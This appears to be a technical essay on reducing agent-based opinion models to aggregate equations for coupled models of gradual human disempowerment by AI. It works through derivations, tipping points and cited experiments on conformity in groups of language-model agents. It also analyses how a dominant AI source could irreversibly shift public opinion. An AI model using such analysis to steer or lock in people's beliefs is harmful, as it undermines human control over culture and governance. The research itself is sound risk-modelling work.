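# Reducing agent-level opinion dynamics to cultural state variables for coupled disempowerment models

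## Background: disempowerment models, opinion models and what a reduction does

An agent-based model of opinion simulates every individual in a population, using a rule for how each one changes their mind. A cultural state variable, or aggregate, is a number computed from all those individuals, such as the share who agree with some position, that represents culture in a larger model of society. Going from the simulation to the number is called a reduction, and it involves choosing the number, finding an equation for how it changes, and working out what the equation leaves out. Most of the methods come from statistical physics and the study of epidemics. The reason to apply them to culture comes from research on AI risk, where several authors now treat the economy, the state and culture as systems that can each weaken human influence in the others.

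### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence gradually, in contrast to scenarios in which AI systems seize power abruptly. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people can live with. This is partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also have implicit control. Firms have needed workers, governments have needed taxpayers and officials, and customs and beliefs have needed people to pass them on, so none of these systems could drift very far from what people want. AI that does the work and the thinking removes this dependence, and with it much of the force behind the explicit controls.

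Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the danger to the connections between the economy, culture and politics. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people buy and vote. Suppose that firms running on AI earn most of a country's income. They can pay for media and lobbying, a public that has come to trust AI with decisions is less likely to vote for limits on it, and weaker limits let the firms grow. Kulveit and colleagues think that such loops could cause people to lose influence irreversibly. Their argument is verbal and gives the direction of each effect but not its size, which determines whether a small loss of influence fades or grows.

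*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A coupled model can keep that assumption by treating AI's economic role as an outside input that always rises, or drop it by treating that role as a variable that events in the other systems can slow. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral", because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work for this, from 2014, which is thin support for a claim about which system moves first. Equations would at least make the claim precise, since it amounts to saying that culture influences politics and the economy much more than they influence culture.

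Some authors have begun to write such equations, and their systems are small. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) has three variables: human cognitive capacity, the quality of collective data and the capability of AI models. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tracks the human capacity to make decisions and the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, but has no variable for what people believe. Sahoo chose differential equations over an agent-based simulation because they are easier to solve, so there are no simulated individuals to check the equations against. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* instead analyses which groups of people are decisive for which choices. Any representation of culture would have to fit into systems of about this size, which leaves room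 for one or two variables, perhaps three.

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, practices and values, as well as art and media. An opinion variable captures only a small part of this. It records what people think about a question that the modeller fixed in advance, but not who writes the songs or the news. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, which leaves out "cultural dynamics", meaning the distribution of shared values, norms and practices. The distinction is not sharp, since they also note that researchers often formalise norms and personal values in much the same way as opinions. The share of people who think an AI system should set interest rates can therefore represent a belief, and perhaps a value. The share of news that AI writes needs its own variable, or else it enters the model only as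 the strength of an influence on what people think.

### Four models of opinion

Opinion models differ in how they represent an opinion (as a yes or no, or as a point on a scale) and in what makes a person revise it.

The simplest opinion model is the voter model, which Holley and Liggett proposed in 1975. Each person holds one of two opinions, and at each step a randomly chosen person copies a randomly chosen contact. A finite population always ends in unanimity, which is permanent because nobody is left with a different opinion to copy.

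The noisy voter model adds spontaneous changes of opinion to the voter model, so unanimity is no longer permanent. According to *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016), nearly the same model appears under other names in research on catalytic reactions and on herding in financial markets, and researchers have used such random changes to reproduce statistical regularities in real elections.

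In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, opinions are points on a scale, and each person stays partly attached to a private view. Someone with a private view of 0.2 who gives 70% of the weight to contacts whose opinions average 0.8 moves to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Disagreement can persist indefinitely even when everyone is connected.

Bounded confidence models also represent opinions on a scale, but people average their opinions only with those within a fixed distance of their own. If that distance is too small, the population splits into clusters that no longer influence one another.

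Starnini and colleagues call the voter model's realism limited, and that is fair, since people have private views and discount the views of people who think very differently. The voter family is attractive because mathematicians can solve much of it exactly, so we can see what an approximation gets wrong.

### The running model

A noisy voter model with one addition can serve as a test case for every method of reduction. The addition is a dominant source: one sender, such as a widely used AI system or a broadcaster, that reaches most of the population and always takes the same position. There are N agents. Write $o_i = 1$ if agent i holds the source's position and $o_i = 0$ if not, and let $q_i$ be the share of agent i's contacts who hold it. Each agent copies a random contact at rate c, switches spontaneously at rate a, and adopts the source's position at rate s. (A rate of 0.1 per month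 means that the event comes about once in ten months on average, at unpredictable moments.) The rates at which agent i changes its mind are then

$$\text{rate}(0 \to 1) = a + s + c\,q_i, \qquad \text{rate}(1 \to 0) = a + c\,(1 - q_i).$$

The values c = 1, a = 0.05 and s = 0.1 per month are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. With these values, an agent with ten contacts, four of whom hold the source's position, adopts that position at a rate of 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.55 per month. An agent with the same contacts who already holds the position abandons it at a rate of 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 per month. The contacts contribute more to these rates than the source does, but the source always pushes every agent towards its position, while contacts push in both directions.

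Peralta, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model*, analysed a more general model. It has two spontaneous rates, $a_0$ for adopting opinion 1 and $a_1$ for leaving it, and a copying rate h that multiplies the share of disagreeing contacts raised to a power α. Setting $a_0 = a + s$, $a_1 = a$, h = c and α = 1 gives the running model, so their results apply to it. A dominant source therefore has exactly the same effect as a population's own leaning towards opinion 1. Records of who changed their mind, and when, can reveal the difference between $a_0$ and $a_1$, but attributing that difference to the source requires assuming that, without the source, spontaneous switching would be equally common in both directions.

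Papers also parameterize random opinion changes differently. In *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018), a is the probability that an update is random, and a random update gives the agent either opinion with equal probability, regardless of its current one. Only half of these updates change the agent's opinion, so a formula from that paper needs a factor of two to match one written in terms of switching rates.

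### Why the full model is too large

If each agent either holds the source's position or does not, two agents have four possible configurations. Each further agent doubles the number, so N agents have $2^N$. Twenty agents have 1,048,576 configurations. For 300 agents, the number is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, well above the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a million agents, it has 301,030 digits.

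Simulating one history of a million agents is fairly easy, but calculating how likely each outcome is is much harder. The master equation gives these probabilities in full. It is a set of linear equations, one for each configuration, each of which balances the probability flowing into that configuration against the probability flowing out. Nobody can write out this set for a realistic population, let alone couple it to a model of the economy.

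Much of this detail is redundant, though, if every agent can meet every other. An agent's rates then depend only on its own opinion and on the number n of agents who hold the source's position, not on which agents they are. Describing twenty agents therefore takes only 21 probabilities, one for each value of n from 0 to 20, and Peralta and colleagues point out that this description is exact. Dividing n by the population size N gives the alignment with the source, x = n/N, which runs from 0 to 1. Physicists usually rescale x to run from −1 to 1, using m = 2x − 1, and call the result the magnetization. Real people do not meet everyone, and when contacts are limited, x alone omits some information that affects the dynamics.

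### The parts of a reduction

A reduction for use in a coupled model has three parts: a rule that maps the agents to one or more aggregates, an equation for how the aggregates evolve, and an output that the economic and political equations can use. For the running model, with AI's share of the economy K as an illustrative slow variable, they might look like this:

$$x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = F\big(x;\, a, c, s(K)\big), \qquad \text{output} = g(x).$$

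The function F comes from the agents' rules. The term s(K) lets the source grow stronger as AI plays a larger part in the economy, and g might be the level of public support for regulating AI.

Each part can fail separately. Suppose 60% of people in a country with 100 equal-sized districts hold the source's position, so x = 0.6. In a mixed version of the country, every district is split 60 to 40. In a sorted version, 60 districts hold the position unanimously and the other 40 unanimously reject it. If each district elects one representative by majority, supporters of the position win all 100 seats in the mixed country but only 60 in the sorted one, so no function g(x) can give the right number of seats for both. The evolution equation also has a problem, because x alone doesn't determine how often people change their minds. If people talk mainly within their own district, nearly half of all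 conversations in the mixed country are between people who disagree, so copying changes minds constantly, while in the sorted country hardly anyone has a contact who disagrees with them.

Tracking a second aggregate can fix this. It could be the number of active links, which are connections between two agents who hold different opinions, or a measure of diversity or polarization. Each added aggregate adds another equation to the coupled model, which the modeler must justify.

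### Closure

Even with a sensible aggregate, its equation may contain quantities that the reduced model does not track. Starnini and colleagues illustrate this with a simple spreading process, in which each person who has adopted something passes it on to each contact at rate λ. In the notation of the running model,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle o_i\rangle = \lambda \sum_j A_{ij}\,\langle (1-o_i)\,o_j\rangle,$$

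where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if i and j are connected and 0 if not, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many runs. The left side concerns one agent. The right side concerns pairs, because the speed of spreading depends on how often an adopter sits next to someone who has not adopted yet. An equation for pairs contains triples, an equation for triples contains groups of four, and the chain goes on until it has brought back the whole population.

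A closure cuts the chain by assuming that the quantities outside the reduced model can be expressed through those inside it, so that there are as many equations as unknowns. The crudest closure treats agents as statistically independent and replaces $\langle o_i o_j\rangle$ by $\langle o_i\rangle\langle o_j\rangle$. If every agent also responds to the population average instead of its own contacts, the result is the mean-field approximation. The pair approximation cuts the chain one step later. It tracks how often connected agents disagree and neglects correlations over longer distances. In the two countries above, independence implies that a connected pair disagrees with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. This is about right for the mixed country but far too high for the sorted country, where the true figure is close to zero.

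Unusually, the equation for the average of x in the running model closes without any approximation if everyone has k contacts. Each of the two agents at the ends of an active link copies the other at rate c/k. One of these events raises n by one and the other lowers it by one, so they cancel on average, and copying does not affect the trend of x in either the mixed or the sorted country. Copying still adds to the fluctuations, because steps up and steps down both contribute to them. Their size depends on the number of active links, which x does not determine. The cancellation also fails when some agents have many more contacts than others, because people copy the well-connected more often.

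The problem returns with a small change to the copying rule, even when everyone can meet everyone. If agents consult two random contacts and switch only when both disagree with them (the case α = 2 in the model of Peralta and colleagues), the average trend of x depends on the averages of x² and x³, and the equations for those involve still higher powers. The standard closure replaces the average of x² with the square of the average of x. Suppose half of a set of simulation runs have settled at x = 0.1 and the other half at x = 0.9. The average of x is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, but the average of x² is 0.41. An economic or political equation with 0.5 as its input would give the effect of an evenly divided public, even though the public is not evenly divided in any of the runs.

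## From individual switching rates to one equation for the population

The equation for the running model's average needs no closure when everyone has the same number of contacts, but deriving it in full shows where the usual assumptions come in. Those assumptions matter little when people copy one contact at a time but a great deal when people respond to a majority.

### Deriving the equation

Suppose that every agent can meet every other. The share of an agent's contacts who hold the source's position is then x = n/N for everyone, apart from a difference of order 1/N because agents do not meet themselves. N − n agents do not hold the position, and each adopts it at rate a + s + cn/N. The n agents who hold it each abandon it at rate a + c(N − n)/N. Adding up over agents gives the rates at which n rises or falls by one:

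$$W^+(n) = (N-n)\left(a + s + c\,\frac{n}{N}\right), \qquad W^-(n) = n\left(a + c\,\frac{N-n}{N}\right).$$

If 8 of 20 agents hold the position, and c = 1, a = 0.05 and s = 0.1 per month, then W⁺ = 12 × 0.55 = 6.6 and W⁻ = 8 × 0.65 = 5.2 per month, so n rises by 1.4 per month on average.

The master equation now has one line for each n from 0 to N. The probability P(n) of finding exactly n agents with the source's position gains only from the two neighbouring values:

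$$\frac{dP(n)}{dt} = W^+(n-1)P(n-1) + W^-(n+1)P(n+1) - \left[W^+(n) + W^-(n)\right]P(n).$$

To get from these lines to a single equation, multiply each by its n and add them all up. Every upward step adds one to n and every downward step subtracts one, so what remains is

$$\frac{d\langle n\rangle}{dt} = \langle W^+(n) - W^-(n)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets again stand for an average over many runs.

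This is usually the point at which a modeller has to assume independence, because both rates contain the copying term cn(N − n)/N, whose average depends on the average of n². In the running model the term is the same in both rates and drops out first. In the group of 20, copying produces 4.8 upward and 4.8 downward steps per month. Dividing what is left by N, and writing x for the average share, gives

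$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-2x) + s(1-x).$$

Spontaneous switching pulls x towards one half, and the source pulls it towards one. When s = 0, the equation reduces to the one Starnini and colleagues give for the noisy voter model.

Applying the equation to a single country, rather than to an average over many simulated ones, also assumes that N is large. Jhawar, Morris and Guttal (2018), in *Deriving mesoscopic models of collective behaviour for finite populations*, worked out what happens when N is large but finite. Their model of foraging animals choosing between two food sources is the running model without the dominant source. They expanded the master equation for small steps of size 1/N and obtained a steady trend plus random noise that shrinks as 1/√N, with the copying rate appearing only in the noise.

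### Why imitation does not affect the average

Setting dx/dt to zero gives the equilibrium

$$x^* = \frac{a+s}{2a+s}.$$

For a = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the equilibrium is 0.75. From any starting point, the gap to equilibrium shrinks exponentially at rate 2a + s, which is 0.2 per month here, so about 63% of the gap closes in five months.

If both influences are much weaker, with a = 0.002 and s = 0.001 per month, and c stays at 1, an agent switches spontaneously about once in 500 months, and the source converts an agent who disagrees with it about once in 1,000 months. Even so, x* = 0.003/0.005 = 0.6, a lead of 20 percentage points for the source. Copying accounts for about 99.5% of all changes of opinion in this equilibrium but doesn't affect its position, which depends only on the ratio of s to a. With influences this weak, however, a population that starts evenly split needs about eleven and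 a half years to get halfway to 60%.

The result would be the same with c = 0 or c = 100. Measuring x in equilibrium gives s/a = (2x − 1)/(1 − x), which is 0.5 in this example, and measuring how fast x recovers after a disturbance gives 2a + s. Neither measurement depends on c, so we cannot infer from the average how strongly people imitate each other. Starnini and colleagues warn that people commonly mistake a rate equation for a definition of the individual rates. That mistake would be serious here because infinitely many individual rules, one for each value of c, lead to the same equation.

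If nobody ever switches spontaneously, x* = 1 however weak the source is. This case is extreme, but it shows that we can't judge a source's effect from its strength without also knowing how often people switch spontaneously.

The linear equation has exactly one equilibrium. If the source disappears, x slowly returns to one half. A coupled model that uses this equation for culture therefore cannot produce an irreversible cultural shift from culture alone. Any lock-in of the kind Kulveit and colleagues fear would have to come from the economic and political equations, or from a different rule for how people change their minds.

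### A rule with two stable states

One such rule comes from the physics of magnets, where it goes by the name of the Curie–Weiss model. Each agent reconsiders its opinion at random moments, on average once per unit of time. It looks at the whole population and chooses the source's position with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+b)]\right\},$$

where m = 2x − 1. The parameter β measures conformity, and b measures bias, meaning a leaning towards the source's position (or away from it, if b is negative). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

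Suppose b = 0 and 60% of the population hold the position, so that m = 0.2. At β = 1 an agent chooses the majority's opinion with a probability of just under 60%, almost as if it had copied one random contact. At β = 2 the probability is 69%, which is higher than the majority's share of the population, so the majority grows and the probability rises further.

The equation for the population follows as before. Agents without the position adopt it at rate P and agents with it abandon it at rate 1 − P, so dx/dt = (1 − x)P − x(1 − P) = P − x, or in terms of m

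$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \tanh[\beta(m+b)] - m.$$

No terms cancel this time, so the exact equation contains the average of tanh[β(m + b)] over all runs. The mean-field equation replaces this average with the same function evaluated at the average m. The approximation is good when N is large and all runs start from the same m, but poor when the runs have split between two outcomes.

Equilibria are the solutions of m = tanh[β(m + b)]. With β = 2 and b = 0.2, there are three, at which 99%, 28% and 6% of agents hold the source's position. The population moves towards 99% if it starts above about 28%, and towards 6% if it starts below. In the 6% state, nearly everyone holds the opinion they lean against, because nearly everyone else holds it. Random fluctuations would eventually move a finite population out of that state, but this can take an extremely long time.

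Whether two stable states exist depends on β and b. As b grows, the lower stable state and the unstable one approach each other, and at a critical value they merge and vanish. At that point the curve tanh[β(m + b)] just touches the straight line m, so the two have equal slopes. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + b)]), which at an equilibrium is β(1 − m²). Setting this to 1 gives

$$m^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta},$$

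and putting this value of m back into the equilibrium condition gives the critical bias

$$b_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

Below β = 1, the population has only one stable state, whatever the bias. The critical bias rises from about 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so a more conformist population can keep its majority opinion against a stronger bias.

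This rule does allow irreversible shifts. Suppose a population with β = 2 is in the lower state and a campaign raises b from 0.2 to 0.3. The lower state no longer exists, so the share climbs from 6% to 99%. Ending the campaign does not undo this, since the upper state also exists at b = 0.2. The population returns to the lower state only if b falls below −0.27.

### Testing the boundary on groups of language models

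Nobody has measured β and b for a human public in this way, but measuring them for language models is easy, because an experimenter can show the same model any majority and record its answer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opposed opinions. Most pairs were political, such as nationalism against globalism, and a few were harmless, such as pizza against pasta. In groups of 50 copies of one model, a randomly chosen agent saw a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions and had to state which opinion it supported. It had no memory and did not know its previous opinion.

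The tanh curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair well, and the measurements fell on a single curve after rescaling by the fitted β and b. De Marzo and colleagues could then determine which side of the boundary each pair was on. For Gemma 3 27B, over 60% of pairs lay in the region with two stable states. Among the small models tested, the share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

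For example, when Gemma groups chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups always moved towards self-identification. Groups that started with 30% favouring self-identification ended up on either side, and those that started with 10% almost always moved towards biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups favoured renewables from every starting point. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck in a second state on the gender question either, so whether that state exists depends on both the model and the question.

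To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten simulations per pair, each starting with 95% of agents on the side that the model leans against. They report that the boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that returned, but they give no count of exceptions. The result is not very surprising, because agents remember nothing and see only the list, so P(m) contains everything that determines how a group will develop. The prediction could fail only if the fitted curve was wrong or if 50 agents were too few for an equation that assumes a large population. The test is still useful because it shows that 50 were enough.

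In a second experiment, which is closer to the problem of a dominant source, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never change their opinion and later removed them. With 35 such agents among 50 ordinary ones, Gemma groups switched sides on the gender question and stayed there after the fixed agents were removed. On energy, even 225 fixed agents produced only a temporary shift. The equation covers this case if m inside the tanh includes the fixed agents, and the thresholds it predicts were close to the observed ones. For β = 2, the formula gives a threshold of about 20 fixed agents per 50 ordinary ones to turn a group against a leaning of 0.2, but only about two to free a group that is stuck on the side it leans against. Agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents hold them, so a single source that supplies much of what people read could have the same effect as many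 fixed agents.

De Marzo and colleagues found the same curve shape with five wordings of the prompt, but the fitted values of β and b shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. As groups grew to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose slightly, while bias tended to fall. Estimating b from small groups would therefore overstate how well a large population resists getting stuck.

Real agents rarely see everyone's opinion. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) applies the same method to agents that each receive k messages. It measures how likely a single agent is to adopt the correct side, given how many of its messages support that side and which side it is already on. It then assumes that each message is correct independently with probability x, the current share of agents on the correct side, and averages over the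 possible mixes of messages. This gives a function from this round's share to the next round's, and the function's unstable equilibrium is the tipping point. The independence assumption fails when agents hear from the same few senders.

### Groups in which contacts differ

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule in which each agent talks to only some of the others. It simulated over 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents who exchanged short messages over eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. Each agent had its own persona or expertise, and the prompt marked each contact as friendly or unfriendly. In the fitted rule, the probability that an agent chooses an opinion is a logistic function (the same S-shape as tanh, running from 0 to 1) of its own leaning plus a weighted sum of its contacts' opinions, with different weights for friendly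 and unfriendly contacts.

El and colleagues scored predictions so that always predicting "no change" earns 50%. On new questions, their rule scored 75–86% for an agent's next opinion and 61–77% when predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions. When they fitted the rule for GPT-4o-mini on random networks and applied it to other kinds of network, including square and triangular grids, it scored 85–98% for the next opinion but 60–89% over all eight rounds. A group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave results similar to those from the smaller models.

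This is good evidence for the switching rule but weaker evidence for reducing a population to one number, because the rule still tracks each agent and each connection. El and colleagues compared it with a mean-field version, in which every agent responds to the overall average. Over eight rounds of political discussion on familiar kinds of network, the mean-field version scored 56% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 76% for the full rule, and 65% for Gemma-3n-E4B, compared with 68%. The gap was probably smaller for Gemma because its agents distinguished least between friendly and unfriendly contacts, so it mattered less who was connected to whom. Marking contacts as unfriendly makes this a hard test for any average, and corrections for the network can recover part of the loss.

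Their fitted rule made individual agents switch back and forth too often, but it reproduced the shares of groups that converged, stayed split or changed sides to within about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics. Repeated runs with identical agents, questions and networks often ended differently, so no model could have predicted each group's outcome reliably. The rule's accuracy on aggregates is still encouraging, because a coupled model depends more on the distribution of outcomes than on the path of any one agent.

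### Different models under the same set-up

Despite these successes, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI populations share one law with slightly different parameters. In its experiments, 100 agents debated in pairs whether a ship whose parts have all been replaced is still the same ship. Opinions were on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and after each exchange an agent could move one point towards its partner, move one point away, or stay put. Half the agents started at each extreme. The networks differed in homophily, the tendency of like-minded agents to be connected.

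When agents had many contacts who held the opposing opinion, groups of Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreement within about 20 of the 100 rounds. In the best-mixed networks, they moved towards agreement even when only 10% of agents had agreed at the start. Groups of Gemma 3 4B hardly moved in any network, including when opinions started split 70 to 30 or 90 to 10. When Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its contacts, Gemma groups moved as well, mostly towards agreement where contact between the camps was frequent.

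The Gemma agents had switching rates near zero until they had access to others' opinions. The tanh rule has no parameter for this, because an agent that reconsiders ignores its present opinion. That suited the agents in the study by De Marzo and colleagues, which had no access to their own previous opinions. A rule for agents with that access needs a persistence term, like the one in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*. Persistence may also explain why Gemma looks conformist in one study and immovable in the other, since De Marzo and colleagues showed agents a list of opinions and no arguments. However, the two studies used Gemma models of very different sizes, so this explanation is only plausible.

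For AI populations, a rule with two or three fitted numbers can predict where a group will settle, as long as the model, the question, the prompt and what the agents see all stay the same. Changing any of these can give a population two stable states instead of one, or stop it from moving at all. Anyone modelling a society of AI agents would therefore have to measure β and b again for each new model.

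### What carries over to people

Whether a human public has tipping points depends on how people's tendency to switch opinions rises with the share of their contacts who disagree. Psychologists dispute the shape of this relationship, and Starnini and colleagues describe the dispute in terms of α, the exponent on that share. Social impact theory puts α below 1, because each additional person who disagrees adds less pressure than the one before. Research on conformist learning puts it above 1, so that small minorities have little influence. One analysis of experimental data favoured conformity but could hardly distinguish it from α = 1, the value in the voter model. Some of the disagreement may come from the experiments, since people without a firm prior opinion respond differently from people who have one.

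The exponent makes a large difference to what a dominant source can do. Take the running model with c = 1 and a = 0.05, and compare α = 1 with α = 2, the rule under which two contacts must both disagree. The mean-field equation for α = 2 is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-2x) + s(1-x) + c\,x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

Without a source, the population with α = 1 settles at 50%, while the one with α = 2 settles at either 5% or 95%, depending on where it starts. If the second population starts at 5%, adding a source with s = 0.1 eliminates the lower state, and the share rises to 95%. The same source raises the share in the first population to 75%. Once the source is removed, the first population drifts back to 50%, but the second stays at 95%. A population with α below 1 also returns to 50%, because copying then favours the rarer opinion.

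Experiments with language models cannot show which of these populations is more like a real one. El and colleagues still call any resemblance to human opinion dynamics "a hypothesis for future work", even though their agents learned from human writing and some had personas based on real people. The tanh curve describes how a model answers after reading a list of other agents' opinions. People see few of the opinions around them, remember past arguments and often have reasons not to change their minds. Until someone measures α or β for people on questions such as how much power to give to AI, a coupled model should include both a public that recovers when the source goes away and one that does not.

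## Corrections for who is connected to whom

In the equations so far, every agent responds to the whole population. Real people hear from a limited number of others, some have far more contacts than the rest, and people in contact tend to agree. Modellers correct for unequal numbers of contacts by grouping agents, and for agreement between contacts by counting active links, which are connections between agents who disagree.

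### Grouping agents by number of contacts

Heterogeneous mean-field theory puts agents with the same number of contacts in one group and gives each group its own equation. Let $P_k$ be the share of agents with k contacts, $x_k$ the share of those agents who hold the source's position, and μ the mean number of contacts. Take the plain voter model first, with a = s = 0. An agent with 50 contacts sits at the end of 50 connections, so following a random connection leads to that agent ten times as often as to one with five contacts. If the numbers of contacts of connected agents are otherwise unrelated, a copied contact holds the position with probability

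$$\omega = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_k k\,P_k\,x_k.$$

This is an average in which each agent counts in proportion to its number of contacts, which network scientists call its degree. Each group adopts the position at rate cω and abandons it at rate c(1 − ω), so

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = c\,(\omega - x_k).$$

Every group moves towards ω. Multiplying each equation by $kP_k/\mu$ and adding them up gives dω/dt = 0, so copying leaves the degree-weighted average unchanged, although it can change x. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) shows that this conservation law holds for the average over many runs on any network whose connections run both ways. It holds because an agent with k contacts copies each of them at rate c/k, and weighting the agent by k cancels the factor of 1/k.

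Adding spontaneous switching and the source gives dω/dt = a(1 − 2ω) + s(1 − ω), which is the earlier equation for x with ω in place of x. The equilibrium is still 75% for a = 0.05 and s = 0.1, but x can approach it very differently. Suppose 10% of agents have 50 contacts, the rest have ten (so μ = 14), and only the well-connected agents hold the source's position at the start. Then x starts at 0.10 and ω at 0.36. With c = 1 per month, x reaches 35% after one month, while the equation without groups gives 22%.

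Unequal contacts also change the equilibrium if the source does not reach everyone. In the same population, a source raises x from 50% to 62% if it reaches only the well-connected 10%, but to 54% if it reaches a random 10%. A coupled model that includes only the number of people who use an AI system would not capture this difference.

### Why hubs speed up consensus

Without spontaneous switching or a source, chance eventually brings a finite population to unanimity. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, calculated how long this takes on average:

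$$T = N\,\frac{\mu^2}{\mu_2}\left[\omega \ln\frac{1}{\omega} + (1-\omega)\ln\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right],$$

where $\mu_2$ is the mean of the squared number of contacts and time runs in rounds in which each agent copies once on average. The factor $\mu^2/\mu_2$ is 1 if everyone has the same number of contacts and smaller otherwise. When an agent with k contacts changes its mind, ω moves by k/(μN), so well-connected agents (hubs) make it take larger random steps, and it reaches 0 or 1 sooner.

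In the population with two groups, the factor is 196/340 = 0.58. For a million agents who start evenly split and copy once a month, hubs shorten the average time to consensus from about 58,000 years to 33,000, which is still too long to matter for any policy question. The effect is much larger when a few agents have a very large number of contacts. Sood and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents with a mean of eight contacts, where the share of agents with k contacts fell as $k^{-2.5}$. Well-connected and poorly connected agents started on opposite sides. The gap between them closed in about two rounds, and the run reached consensus after 1,742 rounds. In a population of the same size where everyone can meet everyone, consensus from an even split takes about 139,000 rounds on average.

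The weights depend on who starts an exchange. If agents pass their own opinion to a random contact instead of copying one, the conserved average weights each agent by 1/k, where k is its number of contacts. Consider a hub connected to N other agents who all disagree with it and have no other contacts. Sood and colleagues find that the hub's opinion spreads to everyone with probability one half when agents copy opinions, but with probability of order 1/N² when they pass them on. Before choosing which average to track, a modeller therefore needs to know whether people look up opinions or receive them unasked.

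The formula for T also applies only when connections run both ways. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* describes consensus times as "poorly understood" on unequal networks where influence runs one way, as from an author to readers. The running model avoids part of this problem by keeping its one-way source outside the network.

If a population consists of separate communities, grouping agents by number of contacts does not help, and the model needs one equation per community. Sood and colleagues analysed two equal-sized communities in which each agent is connected to everyone in its own community and a few agents in the other. All agents have about the same number of contacts, so heterogeneous mean-field theory puts them in one group. With 10,000 agents in each community and one outside contact per agent, copying takes about 5,000 rounds to close 63% of an initial gap between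 the communities, compared with about 50 rounds when each agent has 100 outside contacts.

### Deriving the pair approximation

Grouping still treats an agent's opinion as independent of its contacts' opinions. The pair approximation drops that assumption by tracking a second aggregate, the density of active links ρ, defined as the share of all connections that join agents who disagree. *Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks* (Vazquez and Eguíluz, 2008) derives the equation for ρ in the plain voter model.

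Take an agent with k contacts, n of whom disagree with it. It switches at rate cn/k. Its n active links then become inactive and its other k − n links become active, so the number of active links changes by k − 2n. The network has μN/2 links in total. Averaging over agents gives

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2c}{\mu}\left\langle \frac{n}{k}(k-2n)\right\rangle = \frac{2c}{\mu}\left\langle n - \frac{2n^2}{k}\right\rangle.$$

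The average of n depends only on ρ, but n² counts pairs of contacts who both disagree with the agent between them. These are chains of three agents, and the reduced model does not track them. The closure assumes that, once we know an agent's own opinion, each of its contacts disagrees with it independently, with the same probability p. For agents who hold the source's position, p is the number of active links divided by the number of connections that end at such agents, which is ρ/(2x). For the others it is ρ/[2(1 − x)]. The number n then has a binomial distribution, so the average of n² is kp + k(k − 1)p². Inserting this for both opinions gives

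$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2c\rho}{\mu}\left[(\mu-2) - (\mu-1)\frac{\rho}{2x(1-x)}\right].$$

For μ > 2, ρ settles where the bracket is zero. Since 4x(1 − x) = 1 − m², this plateau is

$$\rho = \frac{\mu-2}{2(\mu-1)}\,(1-m^2).$$

With eight contacts per agent and an evenly split population, the plateau is 6/14 = 0.43. This is lower than the mean-field value of 0.5 because an agent who has just copied a contact agrees with that contact. With 50 contacts the plateau is 0.49, so the correction is small.

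Vazquez and Eguíluz compared the theory with 1,000 simulated runs on each of four kinds of random network, with a mean of eight contacts and up to 10,000 agents, and found good agreement. In a single run with a mean of four contacts, ρ fell to about one third within roughly one round. It then followed the parabola given by the plateau formula as m drifted at random, until the population became unanimous. Fewer active links also mean fewer changes of mind, so this drift is slower and the time to consensus is multiplied by (μ − 1)/(μ − 2), an increase of 17% for a mean of eight contacts. *Ordering dynamics of nonlinear voter models* (2023) extends the method to more than two opinions and finds a separate plateau for each number of surviving opinions.

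The same method applies to the running model, where spontaneous switching adds 2a(1 − 2ρ) to dρ/dt and the source adds 2s(1 − x − ρ). If everyone has eight contacts and c = 1, a = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the equilibrium value of x is 0.75, and that of ρ is 0.33 instead of the uncorrected 0.375. Near equilibrium, ρ recovers from a disturbance at a rate of about 2 per month, ten times as fast as x.

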